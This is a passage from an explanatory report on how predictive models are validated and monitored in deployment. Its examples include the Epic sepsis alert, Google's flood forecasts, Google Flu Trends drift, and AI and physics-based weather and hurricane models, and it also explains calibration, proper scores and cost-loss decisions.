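Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the independent results broadly agree with the developer's. Version 1, which ran silently in the background, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the same four systems. Version 2 kept most of its accuracy, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test.

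The variation between sites still matters to a buyer. Michigan's base rate was more than twice MetroHealth's, which should have raised its precision, but its precision was lower because the model was worse at distinguishing patients with the condition from those without it. Wong and colleagues suggest that infections caught outside hospital are easier to predict than those that develop in hospital.

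The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The apparent alert load depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual predictions. The software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a stay can count as a success if any one of its scores crosses the threshold before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) scored version 2 both ways. The AUC was 0.86 and precision 14.5% when counted by hospital stay, but 0.62 and about 4% when counted by prediction, or roughly 24 false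 alerts for every true one. The per-prediction figures are closer to what a nurse who answers each alert experiences, although a hospital can silence repeats.

All four health systems had retrained version 2 on their own past patients, so the results do not show how it performs without local retraining. The alerts were also live, which could have inflated the measured accuracy. Researchers who apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records infer that a clinician suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help make the patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

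### Google's river flood model

Google publishes river forecasts up to seven days ahead on a free site called Flood Hub. A neural network makes the forecasts from a year of past weather, a weather forecast and fixed features of the land that drains into the river. It does not need measurements of the river's flow to make a forecast, so Google can run it where there is no gauge.

In *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested the first version against 5,680 gauges. They divided the gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every gauge had served as a test. They also withheld the test years, and a margin of a year around them, from training, so the test combined new places with new years.

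They compared Google's model with GloFAS, the European Union's physics-based global flood system. GloFAS had an advantage because its developers had already adjusted it to some of the test rivers. For floods of a size expected once in two years, Google's model still scored better at 70% of gauges on a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. For floods expected once in one, two or five years, its forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates.

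A random split is an easy test of accuracy in new places, because a withheld gauge can still have neighbours on the same river in the training data. The researchers also withheld whole river systems, climate zones and continents, but their headline results come from the random split.

Their scoring rule did not penalize consistent errors in the amount of water. It compared the model's flow with the model's own flood threshold and the gauge's flow with the gauge's threshold, so a model that always predicted half the true flow could still score perfectly. Taccari and colleagues scored their own model both ways for floods expected once every 18 months. Precision was 85% with separate thresholds and 42% when both flows had to cross the gauge's threshold. A forecaster can correct for a consistent error by using the model's own threshold, but an engineer who needs the height of the water cannot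 rely on the 85%.

In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) independently scored Google's released forecasts for the year from October 2020. They work at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin and were presenting a rival model, which did about as well as Google's.

| Region | Gauges | Google version 1, median NSE | GloFAS, median NSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 102 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
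| Europe | 124 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| North America | 738 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Oceania | 61 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| South America | 8 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| All | 1,033 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

This was a temporal validation, since Google's model had trained on other years from the same gauges. North America has 71% of the gauges, so it largely determines the overall figure. Nearing and colleagues had written that AI could bring African forecasts to a level similar to those available in Europe. The table is consistent with that if Google's African forecasts are compared with GloFAS's European ones (0.26 against 0.13), but Google's own model was far better in Europe than in Africa. Regional rankings depend on the measure. In the 2024 study, the model scored best in the Southwest Pacific for floods expected once in five years, while Oceania has the lowest NSE here.

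Taccari and colleagues also found Google's model slightly ahead of theirs at 1,218 gauges, with a median NSE of 0.62 against 0.52. Two members of the team had worked on the 2024 study, so the comparison is only partly independent. The team gives the test period as 2021 to 2024, but Google's released forecasts end in 2021, so the period covered by both models may be much shorter.

Flood Hub now runs a newer model. *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a Google team, compared it with the first version on 1,222 rivers from 2016 to 2023. Forecasts six days ahead matched the old model's same-day estimates on rivers whose gauges had supplied training data, but on rivers without such data, only forecasts one day ahead did. "Matched" here means that the team found no significant loss of accuracy, which is weaker evidence than showing that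 the two were equal.

At seven days ahead, the new model's median NSE was 0.64 on rivers with local training data and 0.48 on those without. The improvement on rivers without local data came from adding forecasts from the GraphCast weather model. Without GraphCast, the new model scored 0.37 on those rivers, the same as the old model, so training on many more rivers had not made up for the lack of local data.

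Only a few per cent of the world's river basins have gauges, and rich countries have more of them, so the one-day gain is the better guide for most of the places Google wants to reach. Google's *Access Flood Virtual Gauges* puts Flood Hub's coverage at over 150 countries and 700 million people. According to Bellingcat's *Google Flood Hub*, the site by default shows only locations where Google has enough data to evaluate its forecasts, but users can choose to see the rest. Cohen and colleagues scored daily flow, not flood warnings, so their results do not give the new model's false-alarm rate, which matters to aid agencies that release money based on a forecast.

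### Drift and how monitoring detects it

Drift is a loss of accuracy over time because the data or the world has changed. Google Flu Trends is a well-known case. From 2008 it used the popularity of 45 search terms to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. Its developers had picked the terms from 50 million candidates because their popularity had risen and fallen with past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

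Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches, passed a test on later data that its developers had set aside. Its estimates for 2007 and 2008 had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's. It then underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, and Google revised it. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, its estimate was about double the CDC's. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that it had overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had altered how often people used the search terms the model relied on. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

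A correlation cannot reveal this kind of error, because estimates that are exactly double the truth correlate perfectly with it. Plotting the weekly differences would have revealed the error. If a model is as likely to be too high as too low, and each week's error is independent, the chance of eight overestimates in a row is 1 in 256. The CDC's figures arrived about two weeks late, so an analyst could have questioned the estimates within a few months.

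Analysts can monitor a platform's inputs and number of alerts immediately, without waiting for outcomes. A sudden rise in missing blood results, or a doubling of alerts, suggests that something has changed but does not show whether accuracy has fallen. To check accuracy, they can also compare predictions with outcomes as these arrive. River gauges supply outcomes every day, while a hospital may need weeks to establish who had sepsis.

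The number of cases limits what the second approach can detect. If a hospital expects 20% of its alerts to be correct and has 400 alerts a month, the monthly figure will nearly always stay between 14% and 26% when only chance is affecting it, so a fall to 10% would stand out. With 25 alerts a month, the range is 0% to 44%, and the same fall would look normal.

Treatment also complicates monitoring, since precision can drop because the model has become less accurate or because staff are preventing more cases. Running a model silently before launch, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids this problem. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

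### Which hospitals test their own models

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses a US survey in which 71% of hospitals reported using predictive models in their electronic records in 2024. The survey asked those hospitals how many of their models they had evaluated on data from their own hospital or health system.

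| Evaluation, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Few hospitals said they tested none of their models, but a substantial minority did not know whether they did. The share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models had risen from 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023. The official headline figure for accuracy testing in 2023 was 80%, but news reports of a *Health Affairs* study of the same data gave lower figures, probably because the study counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Healthcare Dive, for example, reported 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias.

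In 2024, 41% of independent hospitals evaluated their predictive AI models for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals in larger systems. These figures apparently count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. For bias, the figures were 31% and 62%. Rates were also lower at government-owned hospitals, small rural hospitals with "critical access" status, and hospitals that did not use the market-leading record software. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often, probably because building and testing models require the same skills.

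These figures may overstate local validation. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the survey did not ask how many patients a test included or what the hospital did with the result. A hospital could also answer yes if another hospital in its system had done the testing, which may explain part of the gap between hospitals in a system and independent ones. The differences among the four health systems in the sepsis study show why a test at a sister hospital may not be enough.

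### From "validated elsewhere" to "valid here"

A buyer who reasons that a model was accurate at other hospitals, and so will be accurate here, relies on several further premises:

1. **The test measured the outcome that matters here.** Epic's first figures rested on billing codes, which the Michigan researchers did not accept as a measure of sepsis.
2. **This site will run the tested version with suitable settings.** Many organisations still run version 1, to which the 2026 results for version 2 do not apply. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37, when it needed 14 to catch 60% of cases, would miss more patients.
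3. **The cases here are similar.** The sepsis model did worse at referral centres with more complex patients, and the flood model did worse on African rivers than on European ones.
4. **The inputs arrive in the same form and at the same time.** The delay in blood counts affected three times as large a share of sepsis cases at Michigan as at Emory.
5. **Nothing important has changed since the test.** Flu Trends met this condition in 2008 and later failed it.

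Good results at many varied sites are stronger evidence that a model will be accurate at a new one, because the spread between sites indicates the range of accuracy to expect there. Four sites are too few to estimate that range precisely. If the four health systems were a random sample of hospitals, a rough 95% prediction interval for the AUC at a fifth would run from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that earlier studies of sepsis alerts in emergency departments found sensitivities from 10% to 100%, although those alerts came from several different systems.

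An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, writing for TechTarget in 2026, that the benefit of local validation and customisation "is consistent with guidance Epic provides customers". The disagreement is about whether every customer can do this work.

### Small sites and shared testing

A small hospital may have neither a data analyst nor enough cases to check a model's accuracy. If 2% of its 1,000 yearly admissions have sepsis, it sees 20 cases a year. If the model catches 12 of them, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so a year of data would not distinguish a poor model from a very good one.

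A small hospital may not be able to estimate a model's accuracy precisely, but it can still look for gross failures. It can run the model silently for a month, count the alerts, check that the inputs arrive and review the flagged patients by hand. If 12 of 60 alerts in a year are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct alerts is about 11% to 32%, which is narrow enough to decide whether the nurses can cope with the alerts.

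A shared testing service could supply the missing staff. It could work like the four-site sepsis study, in which each health system ran a standard analysis on its own records and the researchers combined the results without moving any patient data. Larger institutions can also test their models at smaller ones. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University's health system in the emergency departments of a community system in Ohio.

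Pooling 20 small hospitals with 20 cases each gives 400 cases and a much narrower confidence interval for their average accuracy, but each hospital still has only 20 cases of its own. A hospital that relies on the average is again assuming that its patients resemble the others'. The service can test that assumption by measuring how much results vary between member hospitals, and it can flag any hospital whose alert rate or amount of missing data is unusual.

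River forecasting already has something close to such a service. Public archives hold gauge records from many countries, and Google released its past forecasts, so the Fraunhofer team could score them without Google's help. Sepsis models have no equivalent, because patient records are private and each hospital holds its own. But forecasts for a river without a gauge can't be checked against an archive, while even the smallest hospital has some records to check a sepsis model against. For ungauged rivers, Nearing and colleagues tried to predict from climate and terrain whether the forecasting model would do better or worse than its average, and were right about 73% of the time.

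## Probability forecasts and rare, severe events

A platform can rank cases well and still state the wrong probabilities. If a hospital's software reported half of each patient's true risk of sepsis, the order of the patients and the AUC would be the same as if it reported the true risks, but a nurse would read "20%" for a patient whose risk was 40%. Storm and heatwave warnings also depend on stated probabilities, sometimes for weather more extreme than anything in the model's training data.

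### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Evaluators check this by grouping past forecasts by stated probability and calculating how often the event happened in each group.

The US National Hurricane Center checks the calibration of its outlooks, in which forecasters give each area of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the centre's Atlantic outlooks for 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated. In the seven-day outlooks, cyclones formed more often than forecast when the stated probability was 10% to 30%.

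A useful forecast is not only calibrated but also sharp, meaning that its probabilities are as close to 0% or 100% as the evidence allows. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a single forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average it over many forecasts, and lower is better. A 30% forecast of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry.

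The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best result, on average, by stating their true beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, forecasting q would not always give the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believed there was a 10% chance of a flood would expect a score of 0.18 for forecasting 10% and 0.10 for forecasting 0%, and so would do best to forecast 0%.

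Researchers often turn these scores into a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a reference forecast. If the reference has an average Brier score of 0.10 and a new model has 0.08, the new model's skill is 20%.

### Why a single best forecast hides extremes

Suppose a town's heat record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 10% chance of reaching 42°C and a 90% chance of reaching 34°C. The mean is

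0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 34 = 34.8°C.

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to output this mean, because any other single number has a larger squared error on average. If the same conditions occur on 100 days, the model outputs 34.8°C every time and never signals a record, although the temperature passes 40°C on about ten of those days. A probability forecast gives a 10% chance of passing 40°C on each day, and a hospital or power company can decide whether that is enough to act on. An ensemble supplies such probabilities, since about five members out of 50 would reach 42°C.

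The Brier score covers one threshold, such as 40°C. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or lower, and y is the observed temperature. The term 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if y is at or below z, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in degrees, and lower is better. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare single-number and probability forecasts on the same scale.

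The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the thresholds from a chosen value t upwards:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

It is still a proper score. It depends on both the forecast chance of passing t and how far past t the forecast reached. The scores for the town above, with t set at 40°C, are as follows.

| Score and forecast | If it reaches 42°C | If it reaches 34°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
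| CRPS, probability forecast | 6.48 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| CRPS, single forecast of 34.8°C | 7.20 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| twCRPS, probability forecast | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| twCRPS, single forecast of 34.8°C | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The probability forecast halves the ordinary CRPS but improves the threshold-weighted score by only 10%, even though its probabilities are exactly right. Differences in skill on rare events can be small, so evaluators need many cases to detect them.

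### The case for physics on record-breaking weather

Machine-learning models learn from past weather, so researchers have asked whether they can forecast weather beyond anything in their training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this with ERA5, a reanalysis from ECMWF. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, the years most of the models were trained on. They counted anything beyond those values in 2020 as a record. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

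The team compared three AI models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and shrank beyond five days. The researchers found the same pattern in data from 2018.

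The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES, the physics-based model, had a nearly constant error for cold records and a mild tendency to underestimate record heat and wind. The 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, reported a nearly constant HRES error for heat records too, so the published version is slightly less favourable to the physics-based model.

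The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred, and so missed many. HRES predicted about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times. The AI models tended to make errors on the same events, so consulting three of them protects a forecaster less than consulting three models whose errors were independent.

Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (quoted in Karlsruhe Institute of Technology [KIT], 2026).

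### The case for probabilistic AI on record heat

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, scoring forecasts of near-surface temperature over the world's land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services usually correct raw forecasts this way before issuing them.

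| | Physics, raw | Physics, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS skill, all temperatures, 3 days ahead | reference | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Brier skill, heat records, 3 days ahead | reference | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for every 100 forecast, 3 days ahead | 148 | 72 | 94–96 | 97 |
| Share of records above every ensemble member, all lead times | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

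Threshold-weighted CRPS gave the same ranking. At every threshold from the hottest tenth of past temperatures up to record highs, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics-based ensemble by 22% to 24%, and WeatherGen improved on it by 16% to 20%.

The third row shows one part of tail calibration, which is calibration for extreme events only. It compares the number of records that occurred with the number that the forecast probabilities implied. About 50% more records occurred than the raw physics-based ensemble's probabilities implied. Both AI models also did well on the other part of tail calibration, which concerns how far temperatures go beyond the threshold.

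The fourth row is weaker evidence because an ensemble can lower its share of missed records just by spreading its members more widely. The corrected physics-based ensemble has about the lowest share, but it also forecast too many records. The Brier score penalises such over-forecasting, and the AI models still do clearly better on it.

On 19 July 2022, temperatures in London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their 1979–2017 records. In London, the temperature was higher than any member of the physics-based ensemble forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred. All the ensembles captured the event in Paris. In Brussels, the AI models first forecast temperatures that were too high, then corrected them.

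The result depends partly on the reference data. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of current conditions, which was also part of the AI models' training data. When they switched to ERA5, the AI models no longer consistently did better on records, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. The operational analysis contained 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. An older AI model trained on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all against the operational analysis.

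The researchers therefore tested the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI model had directly trained. Both AI models again outperformed the physics-based ensemble, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records exceeded the forecasts of every AI ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. A city planning for street-level heat should expect more misses than the gridded results imply.

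The study covers one variable in one year, and a few large heatwaves shape the results for each region. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, WeatherGen's skill on records was only 1% to 2%. ECMWF has increased the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since 2022, so the current version may do better.

### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies tested different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and the other AI models in the first study produce a single number close to the mean of the possible outcomes, like the 34.8°C above. HRES runs one physical simulation of how the weather might develop, so its forecast can reach 42°C. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing these AI models with HRES confuses the type of forecast with its quality, and that ensembles should be compared with other ensembles.

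Selecting cases by their outcome adds a bias. Suppose a physics-based simulation forecasts 42°C on ten days, and the temperature reaches 42°C on five of them and 36°C on the other five. The best mean forecast from the same information is 39°C. Over all ten days, the mean forecast has an average squared error of 9, compared with 18 for the simulation. If an evaluator keeps only the five hottest days, the simulation has no error and the mean forecast is 3 degrees too low. The simulation looks better on these days because the evaluator has excluded its false alarms. If experts are judged only on disasters, their safest strategy is to predict disaster every time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

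Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for this problem. In the first, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts and counted both false alarms and misses. These shifts can push a muted forecast over the record threshold, but HRES still had better precision at the same sensitivity. In the second, they selected cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better there too, though on a much smaller set of cases.

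These checks suggest that the difference in targets does not explain the whole gap. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which single-number AI forecasts, after statistical adjustment, carried more information about extremes than physics-based ones. That part of the dispute is unresolved. Whichever explanation is right, someone who reads only the single number from such a model will miss record-breaking events.

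Zhang and Engelke told Physics World (2026) that they were testing probabilistic AI models and suspected that these have similar limits because they learn from the same historical data. The October results are evidence against this for heat. Wessel and colleagues do not rule out that AI models have trouble beyond their training data, but they conclude that any such trouble did not make the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one.

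### Wind, cold and rain

The first study is still the broadest evidence here on record wind and cold. It found that physics-based models did better, but it tested only AI models that give single-number forecasts. Wessel and colleagues did not test record wind or cold, and they describe performance on unprecedented cyclones and extreme rain as an open question. Temperature varies smoothly over large areas, so it provides many cases, while the most damaging winds and downpours are smaller and rarer.

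AI models have had mixed results on individual extreme events. In slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models had forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but had done worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. They left rain out of their study because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024.

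*Evaluating the Predictability of Selected Weather Extremes with Aurora* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well Aurora, a Microsoft model that produces single forecasts, predicted 14 events, including cyclones, freezes and floods. Its forecasts were generally good up to about a week ahead. At two to three weeks, it still placed large weather systems moderately well, but the extreme values had moved closer to normal. A single best forecast tends to move towards normal as uncertainty grows, which is also why the town's forecast stayed at 34.8°C. The study cannot give a general success rate because the researchers chose the events by hand and six of the 14 fell within the model's training period.

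Huang and colleagues also cite a test of seven AI models during the South Asian monsoon, in which errors measured against observations were up to about 15% to 45% larger than errors measured against reanalysis. Testing AI models only against reanalysis may therefore understate their errors in regions where gauges are scarce. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) calls for a fuller evaluation of rainfall forecasts and warns that one or a few years of testing is short compared with the timescales on which the atmosphere varies.

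### How the National Hurricane Center checks its models

The National Hurricane Center has checked its forecasts for decades and now scores AI models the same way. After each season, it compares every forecast of a storm's position and maximum wind with the storm's "best track", a reconstruction made afterward. It compares models only on cases where all of them produced a forecast, so missing forecasts for difficult storms can't improve a model's score.

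NHC first used AI models in its live operations in 2025. The table shows the average errors that year for NHC's official forecast and Google DeepMind's model, with NHC's first in each pair.

| NHC / DeepMind | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, position (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific, position (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
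| Atlantic, maximum wind (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, maximum wind (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than NHC did, except at the longest range in the Atlantic and the shortest in the Pacific. Its wind forecasts were no better than NHC's in the Atlantic at these lead times, and worse in the Pacific. The five-day figures are based on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the Pacific. DeepMind's forecasts were not available early in the season, so the comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones. NHC also scored only the mean of DeepMind's ensemble, so the comparison does not test the model's probabilities.

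Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) promotes "an extra day of warning", but the size of the gain depends on which forecasts are used for comparison. In the 2025 Atlantic figures, DeepMind's four-day position error (111.7 nautical miles) was smaller than the three-day error of the main American physics-based model (128.6), a gain of more than a day. The gain over the National Hurricane Center's own forecasts was roughly 9 hours for three-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 20 hours for four-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific.

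Raw errors can mislead when some seasons are harder to forecast than others. NHC therefore also calculates skill against a simple baseline that uses only the behaviour of past storms and the current storm's recent motion or strength.

NHC's skill in forecasting Atlantic winds three days ahead, relative to the baseline, improved from 43% in 2020–2024 to 50% in 2025, even though its average error rose from 10.9 to 15.8 knots. The baseline's error rose more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots, because the storms were harder to predict.

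Much of the difficulty came from rapid intensification, an increase in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within a day. For Atlantic storms from 2023 to 2025, NHC's official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time when rapid intensification was under way or forecast. Including cases where it was forecast but did not happen reduces the bias from selecting by outcome. Most of that period came before DeepMind's model entered use, so the result can't be used to judge that model.

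Other AI models forecast wind less accurately. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks in 2025 better than the centre's physics-based model but showed no skill on intensity. NHC's tables show that the physics-based model also had little or no skill on intensity. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that ECMWF introduced a statistical correction in August that cut its AI model's intensity error to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble, and has not yet been shown to work on new storms.

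Lowry also published preliminary figures for 2026, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's five-day position forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than NHC's across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. On wind, the two were about equally accurate, and a weighted blend of several models did best. DeepMind also had the smallest position errors for Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii, although its early forecasts shifted far more than NHC's.

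### What Hurricane Isaias can and cannot show

Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. Physics-based models had favoured a weaker, slower storm making landfall farther west, towards Mississippi or Louisiana. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, and its predicted location was the most accurate. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late.

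HurriLab compared the ensembles using the energy score, which extends the CRPS to positions on a map, and adjusted for ensemble size. DeepMind's ensembles scored best, followed by the European and American AI ensembles. The physics-based ensembles scored much worse. The difference mattered to people deciding whether to evacuate the Florida Panhandle.

Isaias is still only one storm, so it is a weak test of the AI forecast. If an ensemble gives a 10% chance of landfall in Florida and the storm goes there, the forecast may still have been well calibrated, since one in ten such storms should do so. Forecasters update their predictions every six hours, but the dozens of forecasts for one hurricane share the same winds and many of the same errors, so they are not independent tests. National news outlets covered the AI forecast after it had proved right, so this case too was selected by its outcome.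 The verdict on Isaias also depends on the measure used. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that DeepMind's model did worse than NHC's blended forecast at predicting the storm's strength.

If the better of two models beats the other on 60% of storms, comparing them on a single storm will give the wrong ranking 40% of the time. Over 11 storms, roughly the number in the 2025 Atlantic comparison, the worse model would still have about a one-in-four chance of winning on most of them, even if the storms were independent. The stronger evidence for DeepMind's track forecasts is that they beat NHC's at most lead times across two ocean basins in 2025 and were ahead again in 2026.

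## When a prediction improves a decision

A forecast has value only if acting on it leads to better results than acting without it. A family in Destin that would have left before Hurricane Isaias anyway gained nothing from a better forecast of the landfall, while a family that would otherwise have stayed could have gained a great deal. The value of a forecast therefore depends on its accuracy, who receives it, what that person can do in response, and how expensive or difficult the response is.

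### The cost-loss rule

Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss L. A user who protects pays C whether or not the event happens. A user who does not protect pays L with probability p, which is pL on average. Protection is the cheaper choice when

C < pL, or p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the user's action threshold. If sandbags cost 20 and prevent flood damage of 100, the user should lay them when the chance of a flood exceeds 20%.

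Now suppose the platform is poorly calibrated, and floods follow 22% of the forecasts that give a 15% chance. The user calculates an expected loss of 15, less than the 20 for sandbags, and does nothing. The true expected loss is 22, so buying sandbags would have been the better choice. Over 100 such forecasts, the user loses 2,200 instead of spending 2,000.

The mistake costs little because 22% is close to the 20% threshold. If the true probability were 60% when the platform stated 15%, doing nothing would cost 6,000 instead of 2,000. But stating 40% when the true probability is 60% would cost this user nothing, because both figures are above the threshold and the user would put out sandbags either way. Calibration errors matter when they put the stated probability on the wrong side of a threshold that somebody uses.

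The rule assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a share r, the threshold rises to C/(rL), so sandbags that stop half the damage are worth laying only if the chance of a flood is above 40%. The rule also assumes that the user cares about average costs. A household that one flood would ruin may sensibly protect itself at a lower probability.

### One forecast, three users

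In a hypothetical example, a river floods in 10% of weeks. A well-calibrated platform forecasts a 40% chance of flooding in one week out of five and a 2.5% chance in the others. Three users each stand to lose 100 in a flood, but protection costs them different amounts.

| Cost of protection | Best policy without a forecast | Average weekly cost without it | With the forecast | With perfect foresight |
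|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Always protect | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | Never protect | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 50 | Never protect | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The middle user protects only in weeks when the stated probability is 40%, and saves 4 of the 8 that perfect foresight would save. The other two users gain nothing because they do the same thing at either stated probability.

Issuing a flood warning in the 40% weeks, instead of publishing the probabilities, would suit the middle user. The first user's average cost would rise from 2 to 2.4 if that user relied on the warning and stopped protecting in the other weeks. A provider that publishes only a yes-or-no warning chooses a threshold for people whose costs it may not know.

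### Net benefit in medicine

Medical researchers use a related measure, net benefit, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pₜ/(1 − pₜ)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts, and pₜ the probability at which the clinician would act.

The formula follows from the cost-loss rule. Acting on a correct alert saves L − C, and acting on a false one wastes C, so the total saving is TP(L − C) − FP × C. Dividing by n(L − C) gives

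TP/n − (FP/n) × C/(L − C),

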